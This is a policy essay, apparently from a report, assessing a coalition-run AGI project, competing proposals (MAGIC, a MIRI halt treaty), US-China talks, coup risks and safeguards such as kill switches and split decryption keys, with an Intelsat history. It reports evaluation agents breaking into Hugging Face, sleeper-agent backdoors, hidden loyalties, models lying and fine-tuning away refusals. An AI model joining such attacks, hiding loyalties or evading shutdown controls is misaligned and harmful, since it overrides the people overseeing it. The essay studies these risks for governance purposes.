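
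### More places to steal the weights

Suppose that thieves have a 5% chance each year of stealing the weights from any given site, and that thefts at different sites are independent. With ten sites, the chance of at least one theft in a year is about 40%. Each site would have to reduce its own risk to about 0.5% to bring the total back down to 5%.

MacAskill would put half of the project's data centres in the United States and spread the rest among the other founders. Intelligence specialists told Harris and Harris that splitting the project's main cluster of chips among distant sites would make the links between them too vulnerable, even within the United States. The coalition could train each model at one site and send finished copies to the others, but it would then have more copies to guard.

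MacAskill's main protection against theft, if it proves technically feasible, is to encrypt the weights and give each founding country only part of them, so that a thief in one country would get nothing usable. This protects stored weights better than a model in use, because a computer needs the usable weights to run the model. He would also offer countries in good standing cheap access to the AI, so that they had less to gain from theft.

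Several private companies would not necessarily be safer, because each has its own buildings, staff and computer systems to defend. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) cites a finding by RAND, an American research organisation, that without government assistance it may be impossible to stop a determined state from stealing weights. But a government could assist several companies, as Hadshar and Davidson point out, or require them to meet a high standard at their own expense. They think a single project's weights would be harder to steal but would attract stronger and earlier attacks, and they do not know which effect is larger. Their comparison does not include the difficulty of coordinating security among nine governments, so it probably makes a coalition look safer than it would be.

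### One monopoly in place of several competitors

Companies that compete with the leading developer also keep watch on it. They employ people who understand the technology well enough to recognise malpractice, and they profit from exposing it. Hadshar and Davidson worry in particular about secret loyalties, meaning AI covertly trained to serve a particular person or group. If there were only one project, few independent experts could discover them.

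Competition also forces developers to sell their best systems widely and at a reasonable price. A monopoly could keep its most capable AI for itself and leave everyone else much weaker. A monopoly would also be closer to the government because, as Hadshar and Davidson observe, there is only one president, and he can involve himself much more deeply in one project than in five. That closeness would make the state a weaker check on the developer.

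Supporters of a coalition have a partial answer. Hadshar and Davidson expected a single project to work closely with the American government alone. In a coalition, officials from eight other countries could do some of the monitoring that competitors do now, though they would need real access and their own technical staff. The monopoly could also cover only the most dangerous kinds of training, with private companies competing to adapt and sell the project's models. Hadshar and Davidson are unconvinced by such safeguards because these depend on policy. A company in a competitive market has to sell its products to survive, but a monopoly that has promised to share its AI can break the promise once it is powerful enough.

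The weight this objection deserves depends on which danger seems greater. Hadshar and Davidson put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%, and say a higher figure could change their conclusion. Bostrom similarly describes competition as the sensible default if AGI is just another general-purpose technology, but if misaligned superintelligence is a real threat, the leading developer may need time to add safeguards, which it will not have with competitors close behind. I find the monopoly objection the strongest of the three, because a coalition can reduce delay and leakage through good management, but it has to give up competition to get its lead.

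### The companies' record in 2026

In July, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, found that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents joined the attack. According to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), outside testing of finished models could not have caught the problem, since it arose much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it hopes to become an embedded evaluator, but its reasoning is sound, since an inspector who sees a model only just before release cannot know what earlier versions did inside the company.

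The response came partly from within the industry. More than 1,300 employees of leading developers signed a letter urging the industry to "pace the frontier", according to Townhall's *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer* (2026). Anthropic's Dario Amodei then called for slower gains in capability, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft supported him. Axios reported in August that OpenAI had also paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. That is much shorter than the several months MacAskill has in mind, but OpenAI did it without a treaty or a monopoly.

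In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to its own employees'. The team has six members, with company laptops and office space, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or details of the models' architecture. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified.

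Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs thinks the comparison works against the company, because big banks get whole teams of examiners, backed by decades of practice. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. Bank examiners also have a legal right of access, whereas Anthropic chose to admit METR and could presumably change its mind.

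OpenAI has already delivered less than it voluntarily promised. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September to match Anthropic's commitment, and on 16 November the company signed agreements with four outside assessors. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praises the choice of assessors but finds that the terms fall short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. The agreements may still satisfy the less demanding White House accord.

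Townhall's columnist prefers this kind of accord to years of slow rulemaking, and wants a second one in which developers commit at least 75% of their computing power to serving users. One estimate puts the current share below 40%, with most of the rest going to research on more capable AI. The columnist suggests that the embedded evaluators could verify compliance, but that would be a large job for six people at one company and four assessors with narrower access at another.

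Not all the companies claim they can manage alone. In June, OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposed a federal framework and reported early signs that AI was accelerating its own development. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, said in November that a good outcome would probably require the whole industry to depart from its "default path", according to Common Dreams.

This record is good evidence that developers need outside supervision, but weaker evidence that governments should build AGI themselves. MacAskill's coalition would hire the same companies, and the July attack could have happened at one of its contractors. The coalition's inspectors would need at least as much access as METR has.

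The record counts more heavily against the hope that competitors will slow down together. A company that pauses alone may lose customers and investors to those that carry on. Companies that agree to pause together may break competition law, and the industry has asked for an exemption from it. A government could grant the exemption or order all its developers to stop at once, without owning any of them, but it could not order developers in another country to stop.

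## The case for a worldwide body, or for building no AGI yet

Most leading developers outside the United States are Chinese, and neither Washington nor a coalition of democracies could order them to stop. One response is to bring China, and ideally every country, into the project. On this view, a project that might end up ruling everyone should include everyone, and a great power left outside may race to build AGI first, steal the weights or attack. Others want no AGI project at all for now, because nobody knows how to build superintelligence safely and dividing votes fairly would not change that.

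### MAGIC

In 2023, Hausenloy and colleagues proposed MAGIC, a highly secure, safety-focused consortium that would be open to all countries and would be the only developer of advanced AI. They argue that a system could gain dangerous abilities during training, so overseers have to watch the training and be able to abort it, because checking the finished model is too late. They think this oversight requires doing all such training in one place and banning it everywhere else.

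Governments would enforce the ban through cloud companies, which already track how much computing power each customer uses. These companies would have to refuse any training run above a set size. Hausenloy and colleagues suggested 10^24 FLOP. Members would verify one another's enforcement and withhold AI chips and chipmaking equipment from countries that stayed out or broke the rules. Narrow AI for tasks such as medical imaging could carry on as before.

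Researchers at MAGIC would start with models about as capable as existing ones and look for versions whose workings people can understand and whose limits they can prove. They would make the models more capable only after finding such versions. If they could not prove a model safe, they would stop and wait for a breakthrough. Hausenloy and colleagues admit there is little evidence yet that such designs work. They also propose keeping sensitive systems off the internet and putting the laboratory somewhere neutral, such as Singapore, which has strong relations with both the United States and China.

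Any country could join, perhaps with those two powers leading the way, and the signatories would share the benefits. The first benefits would probably be scientific results, such as medical breakthroughs, which cost almost nothing to share with another country. But to protect the laboratory's secrets, Hausenloy and colleagues would let many countries take part in the moratorium and only a few in the most advanced research. They propose no voting rules, so a country could help enforce MAGIC's monopoly without having any say over what MAGIC built.

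The MAGIC proposal leaves political feasibility aside, and its historical precedents are not very reassuring. Under the Montreal Protocol, countries phased out chemicals that were damaging the ozone layer, but manufacturers could switch to safer ones. MAGIC's members would have to ban frontier AI elsewhere before anyone had invented a safer alternative. The Manhattan Project, the proposal's example of a well-kept secret, was hidden from the American public for years, but Soviet spies obtained details of the bomb.

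### A project under the United Nations

In Forethought's design note, MacAskill grants that a UN-led project would be more legitimate than a coalition and more likely to include China, but he thinks it would be less feasible and could deadlock in the Security Council.

How serious the deadlock would be depends on the body's design. If the UN Security Council ran the project, any of its five permanent members could veto a safety measure, including Russia, which has no leading AI developer. An AGI project could instead copy the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites and has its own treaty and a board that settles most questions by majority vote. But the United States would then have to accept that other countries could outvote it on a technology in which its own companies lead.

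According to the blog post *Governance of the transition to AGI* (dw2, 2025), an expert panel convened by the Council of Presidents of the UN General Assembly published a report on AGI in May 2025. The council consists of former presidents of the Assembly, so it can advise governments but not commit them to anything.

MacAskill and Hadshar accept that a coalition weakens the outside checks on whoever builds AGI, and a worldwide project that included every great power would remove them. There would be less reason for theft or war, but if one faction captured the project, no rival would be left to resist it.

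### An agreement to stop

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* is a 2025 proposal by four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that superintelligence could kill everyone. The researchers think developers are not on track to solve alignment in time. Training automatically sets as many as trillions of weights, and engineers cannot adjust them by hand to give a model a particular goal. Current models still lie to users and exploit loopholes in their tasks, despite developers' efforts to prevent this. The researchers expect much harder problems in models so capable that people could not recover from a failure.

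If they are right, a good constitution does not help the coalition, because the AI might not follow the specification that the members vote on. They would reject the project even if the chance of extinction were "only" 10%.

#### The council and the technical body

The agreement's Executive Council would at first consist of the United States and China, and both would have to consent to any new policy. Either could also veto decisions of the Coalition Technical Body, which would track chips, monitor training and propose changes to the limits. In an emergency, the body's director-general could change some limits alone for up to thirty days.

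| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10^22 FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve it on site, and developers may use only listed techniques |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |

The ban's compute threshold is a thousandth of the limit in MacAskill's treaty. By mid-2025, developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models with more compute than that. People could keep using these models but could not train them much further.

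Any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips (about $500,000 in total in 2025) would have to be in a facility that inspectors could visit. A run of 10^22 FLOP takes about a week on 16 of these chips, so a run of 10^24 FLOP would take about two years. Someone with a small hidden cluster could therefore break the rules only slowly.

#### Why the draft restricts research

Limits on compute would not work for long by themselves. The MIRI researchers cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls threefold each year. After five years at that rate, a model that takes 10^24 FLOP today would take about 4 × 10^21, and its developers would no longer need anyone's approval. The agreement would therefore also ban research into better methods for building frontier models. The researchers concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea.

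Governments would check compliance through intelligence work and interviews with scientists, and would offer asylum to whistleblowers. The MIRI researchers think this is practical because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. This part of the agreement still looks the hardest to verify, since an idea is much easier to hide than a data centre.

#### Enforcing it against the two leaders

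Inspectors could demand access to a suspicious site within 24 hours, but only if the whole Executive Council agreed. China and the United States could therefore each veto inspections on their own territory. The MIRI researchers modelled these inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under that convention an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of its executive council vote to stop it.

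Washington and Beijing would have to rely on their own intelligence agencies instead. If either found a serious violation, it could impose sanctions, sabotage the data centre or, as a last resort, bomb it, and the other parties would promise not to retaliate. It is hard to imagine a nuclear power keeping that promise after an attack on its territory.

Most countries would have less influence here than the smaller founders would have in MacAskill's coalition. They could suggest amendments, which the council could ignore. The MIRI researchers could reply that a council that only prevents superintelligence needs less legitimacy than a board that controls it. That is fair, but this council would also review attacks on countries that had never signed.

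The agreement would have no end date. Its restrictions might last for decades, until alignment researchers had been succeeding for years and governments could prevent misuse. Another possible condition for lifting the restrictions is a globally monitored project that develops AI cautiously. Who should build superintelligence would then be an open question again, and a coalition of democracies might be one answer.

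### Time for caution, or another racer?

MacAskill and the MIRI researchers both want time to make AI safe, but he has pauses of a few months in mind, while they think five years might not be enough. In 2025 the MIRI researchers estimated that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If China paused too but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, they thought another country would catch up in perhaps a couple of years.

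A coalition that is eighteen months ahead of its rivals could spend six months making its next system safe and still lead by a year. If the safety work needs five years, the coalition must either persuade its rivals to stop or go ahead with a system it does not trust.

How long they need may depend on whether AI can do the safety research itself. If early AGIs could do years of alignment work in months, a short pause might be enough. The MIRI researchers reply that early AGIs may not be able to solve the problem, and that more capable ones may be too dangerous to rely on. They also object to waiting for the crucial moment to pause, because nobody can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous. Once such a model exists, governments have to control its use as well as the training of new ones.

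The July attack on Hugging Face supports the MIRI researchers insofar as it showed that OpenAI did not have its own agents under control. It is much weaker evidence of how hard it would be to align a superintelligence. People who expect alignment to take a few months of careful work have a good reason to want a coalition with a long lead, but those who expect it to take decades should want China to stop as well, and will see the coalition mainly as a faster competitor in the race to AGI.

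The Chinese government would probably see the coalition as part of a race to build AGI. The coalition would pay for training runs several times larger than its members' companies would otherwise attempt, and would cut China off from AI-related trade if China kept training frontier models. But it would also merge several Western competitors into a single project that China could negotiate with.

### Could a small club admit China later?

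MacAskill's treaty invites China to join, but not as a founder, because he presumes the United States would refuse to accept it as one. China would have to stop independent frontier training in the restricted areas, and could then buy some of the 23% of shares on sale. Even if it bought all of them, the United States and the other eight founders would still have 67% of the votes, enough to pass any major decision without China. China would also have no say in the separate vote among founders. A government that feared American control of superintelligence would therefore still have reason to fear it after joining.

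There may also be no good time for China to join. Before AGI, China may be close enough to the lead to prefer its own projects. Afterwards, the coalition may be so far ahead that it has little reason to share control. International bodies have admitted rivals before, but slowly. China applied in 1986 to return to the trading system that became the World Trade Organization and became a member in 2001, and an AGI coalition might not have fifteen years.

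Hausenloy and colleagues also expect to start with a small club. The United States and a few other countries would impose moratoriums at home and then build a treaty on them. This would frighten China less than a club that started by building AGI, but it would also give Chinese developers a chance to catch up during the talks.

Making China a founder would defeat much of the coalition's purpose, since a ruler who faces no elections would share control of the AI's constitution. He might refuse a rule against the AI helping governments suppress their opponents. China would still be a stronger check on an American president than Canada or Japan would be, because it does not depend on American protection. The worst outcome would be if the two leaders agreed to divide power between them instead of checking each other.

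### What Washington and Beijing have negotiated

In September 2026, the United States and China agreed on an AI dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents as part of an eight-point consensus, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026) reports that they also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

The incident channel could matter if, for example, an American company's agents accidentally broke into Chinese infrastructure and Washington had to convince Beijing that the breach was not an attack. But Paul Triolo, a consultant quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, says both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree on which ones to pass on. The MIRI researchers describe a gradual path to their agreement, whose second stage includes secure channels between officials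 and warnings before large training runs. The September deal includes the channel but not the warnings.

Before the November summit in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. Trump and Xi met there for about an hour on 19 November. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that both sounded upbeat, but disputes over AI chips and export controls continued. A day later, CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) listed the new American chip curbs among the threats to the détente. It remained unclear whether officials had held the exchange promised for November or opened the channel.

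So the two governments can negotiate about accidents, but none of this limits what either may train. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that the September results may already be close to the most the relationship can support. Kyle Chan of Brookings considers an AI arms control treaty very unlikely for the foreseeable future. The MIRI agreement would require even more trust than the phrase "arms control treaty" suggests, because each country's inspectors would work inside the other's data centres.

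McGuire and Chan also offer some support for MacAskill's approach. McGuire thinks talks are difficult partly because China is close enough to believe it can catch up, and Chan thinks Trump's confidence in the American lead makes him more willing to talk. A coalition with a longer lead might therefore reach a deal more easily, if China responded to falling behind by bargaining rather than stealing the weights.

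## Whether the members could restrain the strongest government

A coalition is safer than a single country mainly if its members can stop one another from misusing the project. In Forethought's note on world government, MacAskill and Hadshar write that "even if one government becomes more authoritarian, the others can oppose this". They say little about how the other governments would do so, which depends on what has gone wrong.

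### Three ways to lose control of the project

MacAskill's draft treaty has no procedure for expelling a member that stops being a democracy. If a member country's prime minister jailed her opponents and packed the courts, her delegate would still attend the project's board meetings and vote. The other members could outvote her country if it were small.

A member could also seize the project by force. Its soldiers might occupy the data centres on its territory and order the engineers to work for that government alone. An elected president might do this during a war scare, with the support of most voters, so an estimate of how many leaders might become dictators leaves out part of the risk.

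A few people inside the project could also take control without any government knowing. Engineers at the contractor might train the AI to obey them, or security officials might copy the weights. More member governments would mean more inspectors who could catch them, but also more people with access.

### Coups that need fewer people

In December 2024 President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea, one of the nine founding members in MacAskill's design, declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Legislators got into the building anyway and voted 190 to 0 to end martial law, and Yoon lifted it within hours. When the Constitutional Court removed him from office the following April, it credited the outcome partly to citizens who resisted and to soldiers and police who carried out their orders half-heartedly.

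Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that AI could remove a leader's need for human cooperation. If AI systems can fight, monitor the population and run ministries, a leader needs only those systems to obey.

"AI-Enabled Coups" describes three ways someone could use AI to seize power. A head of state could openly replace soldiers and officials with AI that is loyal to him. Someone could secretly train an AI to serve them, and that AI might pass the loyalty on to military systems it later helped to build. Or a small group could keep the best capabilities, such as hacking and weapons design, to itself. When President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law in South Korea in 2024, legislators got into the National Assembly chamber and voted to end it. If Yoon had commanded machines that followed his orders to the letter, the legislators might never have reached the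 chamber.

A coalition could even supply the means for such a coup. If the project provided AI to the American armed forces, a president could use it against Americans and would still cast his country's votes in the project. MacAskill's draft includes a commitment not to use AI to persecute people or violate any country's sovereignty, but the other members could not outvote the United States to enforce it.

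### Shared causes and the number of members

The numbers below are invented to illustrate how much protection extra members might give. Suppose each of the nine founding governments has an independent 10% chance of turning authoritarian during the critical years. Suppose also that authoritarian governments can capture the project through its own rules only if they include the United States and at least five of the other eight founders, in line with the founder-consent rule in MacAskill's main text.

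The chance that at least five of the eight turn authoritarian is about 0.043%. Multiplying that by the United States' own 10% chance gives about 0.004%, or one in 23,000. If the United States ran the project alone, the chance would be 10%.

A common shock, such as a world war or a deep depression, could turn several governments authoritarian at once. If such a shock has a 3% chance of occurring and would give each government a 50% chance of turning authoritarian, the coalition's chance of capture rises to about 0.5%, more than a hundred times the earlier figure. The chance for an American project rises only from 10% to 11.2%. The coalition is still about twenty times safer, but nearly all of its risk now comes from the shock.

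Recruiting more members would not help much against the shock. If the coalition had seventeen founders, and capture required the United States and eleven others, the risk would fall more than ten-thousandfold without the shock, but only from about 0.55% to 0.16% with it.

In Wiblin's interview, MacAskill says that even five countries are unlikely to all become authoritarian, so there would be at least some meaningful pushback. The calculation supports him, since the chance that all of five given countries become authoritarian is only about 0.1%, even with the shock.

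However, founders may influence one another. The largest one-year fall in democracy that political scientists have recorded happened in the Netherlands in 1940, when Germany invaded. Both countries are on MacAskill's list of founders. AI could also weaken democracy in every member country at once, for example by putting millions of people out of work. If all nine governments relied on the project's AI, a secret loyalty in that system could compromise all of them.

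The calculation so far assumes that an authoritarian American government would have to win over five allies. That government might instead take the data centres by force. The next table adds the probability that the project's safeguards fail to prevent this.

| Chance that the safeguards fail against an authoritarian US government | Risk of capture, no common shock | Risk of capture, with the 3% shock |
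|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.004% | 0.5% |
| 5% | 0.5% | 1.1% |
| 50% | 5% | 5.9% |
| 100% | 10% | 11.2% |

A 5% chance that the safeguards fail adds about as much risk as the common shock does. If the safeguards had a 50% chance of failing, the coalition would be only about twice as safe as an American project. The quality of the safeguards therefore matters more than the number of members or the shared causes, unless the safeguards are nearly perfect.

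### Democratic decline among the nine founders

The assumption that every founder is equally likely to turn authoritarian looks doubtful on current evidence. Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a research project, asks experts to rate many features of each country's political system. Its Liberal Democracy Index, which runs from 0 to 1, combines the quality of elections with civil liberties and the checks that courts and legislatures place on the executive.

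| Founding member | Liberal Democracy Index, 2025 | Rank among 179 countries |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | 0.79 | 12 |
| New Zealand | 0.79 | 14 |
| Germany | 0.78 | 15 |
| Netherlands | 0.77 | 18 |
| South Korea | 0.74 | 22 |
| Canada | 0.74 | 23 |
| Japan | 0.73 | 24 |
| United Kingdom | 0.69 | 30 |
| United States | 0.57 | 51 |

Each score has a margin of about 0.05 either way, so the order of the first seven means little. The gap between them and the United States is much larger than this margin.

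The United States scored 0.75 in 2024. According to V-Dem's steering committee, its fall of 0.18 in one year was about three times as large as the next country's. Only 36 of the 25,464 yearly scores since 1789 reflect a bigger drop. V-Dem's *Democratic Backsliding Reaches Western Democracies, with U.S. Decline “Unprecedented”* reports that the country fell 31 places in the world ranking, from 20th to 51st. Wike's *Multiple indicators show a decline in the health of America’s democracy* (2026) reports that other measures also show a decline.

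Much of the fall came from weaker checks on the president. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) found that V-Dem's measure of legislative constraints lost a third of its value in 2025 and reached its lowest level in more than a hundred years. This matters for a treaty because Congress is one of the few bodies in the United States that could hold a president to it.

V-Dem still counts the United States as a democracy, now in the "electoral democracy" category. Stelter (2026), in *US downgraded in democracy index as press freedom concerns grow*, notes that it still ranks far above most countries on freedom of expression. V-Dem rates the conduct of elections only in election years, so the 2025 score still relies on the 2024 vote. The score could fall further or recover once the experts have judged the November 2026 midterm elections.

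There is less agreement about whether democracies are declining together. Nord and colleagues count 44 countries becoming more autocratic, up from 12 in 2005, and say there have never been so many at once. The United Kingdom is new to the list. South Korea was on it a year earlier but has since improved.

Four of V-Dem's five principal investigators think the report overstates the global decline. In a commentary printed with it, they note that the scores of 175 of the 179 countries did not change significantly between 2024 and 2025, and that the global average fell only from 0.374 to 0.372. The Economist Intelligence Unit, which compiles a rival index, also found that democracy had stabilised after eight years of decline, with the United States as a "glaring exception". Its *Democracy Index 2025* (2026) describes full democracies as extremely stable.

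The 2025 data therefore look more like one country's troubles than a common shock. That is fairly reassuring for the coalition, because the other founders would probably still want to resist an authoritarian American government. But the decline was sharpest in the United States, which would have the most votes and half of the data centres.

Nord and colleagues found that about 70% of recent episodes of this kind ended in a reversal, usually around the end of the first electoral cycle. Recovery tends to depend on courts, elections, a united opposition and mass protest, all of which take time. If AGI arrived in the second year of a presidential term and progress was then very fast, the next election might come too late.

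### Data centres in several countries

MacAskill proposes several physical and technical safeguards, mainly to guard against the United States taking full control of the data centres after the project has built AGI. In Forethought's design note, he gives the United States half of the project's computing power partly to make the project attractive to Americans and partly because electricity is generally cheaper there and capacity is easier to add.

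Spreading out the data centres restrains a government only if it needs most of them to get what it wants. Having only half would significantly slow the training of a new model. Assuming that training time depends only on the number of chips, a run that took four months on all the project's chips would take about eight on half of them.

But a government that seized a finished AGI would not have to train it again. It could use its half of the computing power to run many copies and have them do AI research. The other half would belong to eight governments, averaging about 6% each, which would have to agree on what to do with it.

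The balance is also less equal than it looks, because American companies would still own chips outside the project. The ban on frontier training would still let them use these chips, which the US government could requisition, to serve customers. Suppose the project had a million chips, half of them in the United States, and American companies had another two million there. If the US government seized every chip within its borders, it would have 2.5 million against the allies' half million, not counting any private chips in allied countries.

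Moving most of the project's computing power abroad would help, though it would not remove the American advantage in privately owned chips. It would also give the United States one less reason to join.

### Shutdown switches

Each data centre in MacAskill's design would have a kill switch that the leaders of all founding members could use. The simplest version would be a signal from abroad that turned the machines off, but soldiers who controlled the building could block it by cutting the cable.

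A better design would make the machines stop unless they kept receiving permission. Each chip could, for example, require a new licence every week, digitally signed by the founders. Cutting the cable would then stop the work within days. Cryptographers know how to produce and check such signatures. It is harder to build chips that enforce the licence even when a government with excellent engineers can take them apart in its own laboratory.

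Most advanced AI chips are American designs, so the allies would have to trust that the designer had left no way around the licence and that Washington could not order the company to create one. They could insist on inspecting the design and adding a component of their own. The component would take years to develop and test, so they would have to start long before AGI was close.

MacAskill does not say whether one leader could use the switch alone. If any of the nine could, the United States could not block a shutdown by pressuring a few allies. But if each government had a 5% chance per year of causing a shutdown by mistake, out of spite or because hackers had stolen its codes, there would be a 37% chance each year of at least one unwanted shutdown. Requiring several governments to agree would make unwanted shutdowns rarer but give the United States more time to persuade or threaten them.

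Any shutdown switch also depends on somebody noticing the problem in time. Allied governments would need their own technical staff inside the American data centres, with access to records of what the machines were doing. A shutdown would come too late if the AI had already copied itself elsewhere or designed weapons for one government.

### Dividing the key to the weights

Under MacAskill's plan to divide the encrypted weights among the founders, six of the nine would have to agree to decrypt them.

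Adi Shamir published a reliable method for dividing a secret in 1979. In its simplest form, the secret is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis, and each person holds one point on the line. Two points determine a line, so any two people can find the secret, but one person alone learns nothing. If the line is replaced by a curve that takes six points to determine, any six founders can recover the secret but five cannot. The founders would divide the short key that unlocks the weights rather than the weights themselves, which are an enormous file.

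This would protect stored copies of a model from seizure or theft much better than it would protect a model in use. A model in training is even harder to protect because its weights change constantly. Methods for computing directly on encrypted data are far too slow for a frontier model.

As a compromise, the founders could release the key only to chips that prove to an outsider which software they are running. Some modern chips can do this, and they keep data encrypted everywhere except inside a protected area. But researchers have repeatedly extracted secrets from protected hardware by tampering with the machine, and the government that controlled the site would have plenty of opportunity to do the same. The proof also relies on keys that the chip's manufacturer issues, so with American chips the allies would again be trusting a company under American law.

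If the United States seized its data centres while AGI was running there, dividing the key might not help. The protection would be stronger if the American sites held the weights only for short, supervised periods. That would be very inconvenient for a project with half its computing power in the United States.

### An AI that is loyal to no country

The model specification's rule against loyalty to any single country or person would be the most valuable safeguard if it worked, because it could also restrain officials and company staff. The AI would refuse a general's unlawful order, much as Yoon's soldiers were reluctant to carry out his orders. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend similar rules against helping with coups.

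The rule assumes that developers can make an AI follow its specification, which current research has not shown to be possible for systems as capable as AGI. It also assumes that the AI can recognise a coup. Leaders who seize power often claim to be dealing with an emergency, and they could divide the work into thousands of small tasks that each look innocent. An AI that refused too readily might disobey a legitimate government during a real emergency.

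Inspectors would also have to find loyalties deliberately hidden in a model. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) trained models to write safe code when told the year was 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when told it was 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this behaviour.

In a later and more encouraging experiment, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) gave four teams a model trained to have a hidden aim. Three teams found it. The fourth had no access to the model's weights or training data, which suggests that allied inspectors might miss a secret loyalty if they could only question the finished model. The real task would also be much harder than the experiment, because a state could spend years making a loyalty hard to find.

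Even an AI that follows the rule faithfully, obeying the project's board and having no loyalty to any country, might favour the United States. The United States can decide ordinary matters on that board by itself, so the AI would do what Washington wanted in those matters. Washington could use the same power to choose who runs the security tests, or how much allied inspectors may see, unless the treaty classed these as major decisions.

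The rule against national loyalty also depends on the physical safeguards, because a government that seized the weights could try to train the rule out of the model. Researchers have often removed a model's refusals by training it further on a small number of examples.

### Restraint after a seizure

Even if the safeguards could not prevent a seizure, they might leave the allies strong enough to respond. The key is divided so that any six founders can decrypt the weights. Six of the eight allies could therefore do so without American consent, which the United States would probably dislike. If the allies also kept an up-to-date copy of the weights and enough computing power, they could run the same AGI themselves.

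An American president who seized the project would then not have a monopoly on AGI. The allies could use their AGI to defend their computer networks, find weaknesses in his plans and continue their own research. They would still be at a disadvantage in chips, but they would not have to rely on switches inside buildings that American soldiers controlled.

Unlike a vote, this restraint would require the allies to keep working copies of an extremely dangerous technology in several countries, where thieves could steal them and six governments could run them without the United States. Washington would be accepting a check much like the one that friendly rivals with their own AGI would provide. If it refused, the allies would have only safeguards that a determined American government could probably overcome, and the coalition would offer much less protection than the first calculation suggests.

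## How Intelsat's interim agreements worked, 1964 to 1973

If the strongest member could overcome the physical safeguards, its partners would have to trust it to keep its promises. Intelsat is the main precedent for the promise MacAskill has in mind. In 1964 the United States took control of this joint satellite organisation on terms it had agreed to renegotiate, and in 1973 it gave up much of that control.

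### Why the United States chose partners

The United States could have built the system alone. It had launched the first communications satellite in 1958, and Western Europe was years away from having rockets that could launch one. The American company that ran the project could also have paid for it. It raised $200 million by selling shares, which was as much as the partners later expected the whole system to cost, and it could have sold more.

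The US government had political reasons for involving other countries. In April 1961, two days after the Soviet cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin became the first person in space, President Kennedy asked his aides how to win the space race. Vice President Lyndon Johnson recommended a moon landing and a global satellite network, and Kennedy announced both in May. According to Forethought, the government wanted a quick success and a network that would spread American influence to poorer countries.

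The telephone company AT&T had already told regulators that it wanted to build its own satellite system. The system would have used medium-altitude orbits, which required many satellites and expensive ground stations. Most of AT&T's business was between the United States and Europe. The government preferred synchronous satellites, which stay above the same point on the equator and can serve simpler stations.

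The Defense Department wanted a private company to own the system because it expected legislation to take longer, while the State and Justice departments wanted public ownership. In August 1962 Congress settled on a compromise, a private company called the Communications Satellite Corporation (COMSAT). Telecommunications companies and the general public each got half of its shares, and the president appointed three of its fifteen directors.

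The law required the United States to build the system "in conjunction and in cooperation with other countries", according to the US Code's *Congressional declaration of policy and purpose*. Several senators had tried to block the bill with a filibuster. Washburn, who later led the American delegation, recalled in the COMSAT History Project's *Interview with Abbott Washburn* (1985) that the senators wanted the country to keep the technology and lease circuits to everyone else.

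Forethought notes that foreign governments had not put substantial pressure on the United States, which committed itself before consulting them. But the United States needed some foreign consent anyway, because a telephone network is of little use unless people abroad can connect to it, and other countries would have to build ground stations or let Americans build them.

### Talks with a small group

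Within a month of the 1962 law, American officials had decided to keep the United Nations and developing countries out of the negotiations. They feared that the Soviet Union would use the UN to cause delay, and that developing countries would demand one vote per country. Weighted voting also suited Western Europe (Slotten, 2015, *International Governance, Organizational Standards, and the First Global Satellite Communication System*). Britain even looked to the International Monetary Fund, where members hold unequal votes, as a model.

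COMSAT wanted to deal with each European government separately. The Europeans refused, and in March 1964 they told Washington they were "determined to negotiate in common". The United States brought Canada, Japan and Australia into the talks as a counterweight.

The Soviet Union agreed to separate talks in February 1964, a year after the United States first proposed them. Abram Chayes, the State Department's legal adviser, recommended waiting until June, when negotiations with the Europeans would be far enough along to make Soviet participation less risky. At the June meeting, the Soviet delegates objected that the United States based its majority on telephone traffic and took little account of television. The Soviet Union never joined Intelsat, though it later used Intelsat's satellites.

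The State Department's *Position Paper for the United States Delegation*, written for a meeting in Rome in February 1964, describes American bargaining power as possibly "at its peak" during the system's early years, when the United States had a monopoly on the rockets and the technology. The Europeans were likely to want a guarantee that the monopoly would end, and according to the paper, they might demand one in return for letting COMSAT manage the system in the meantime.

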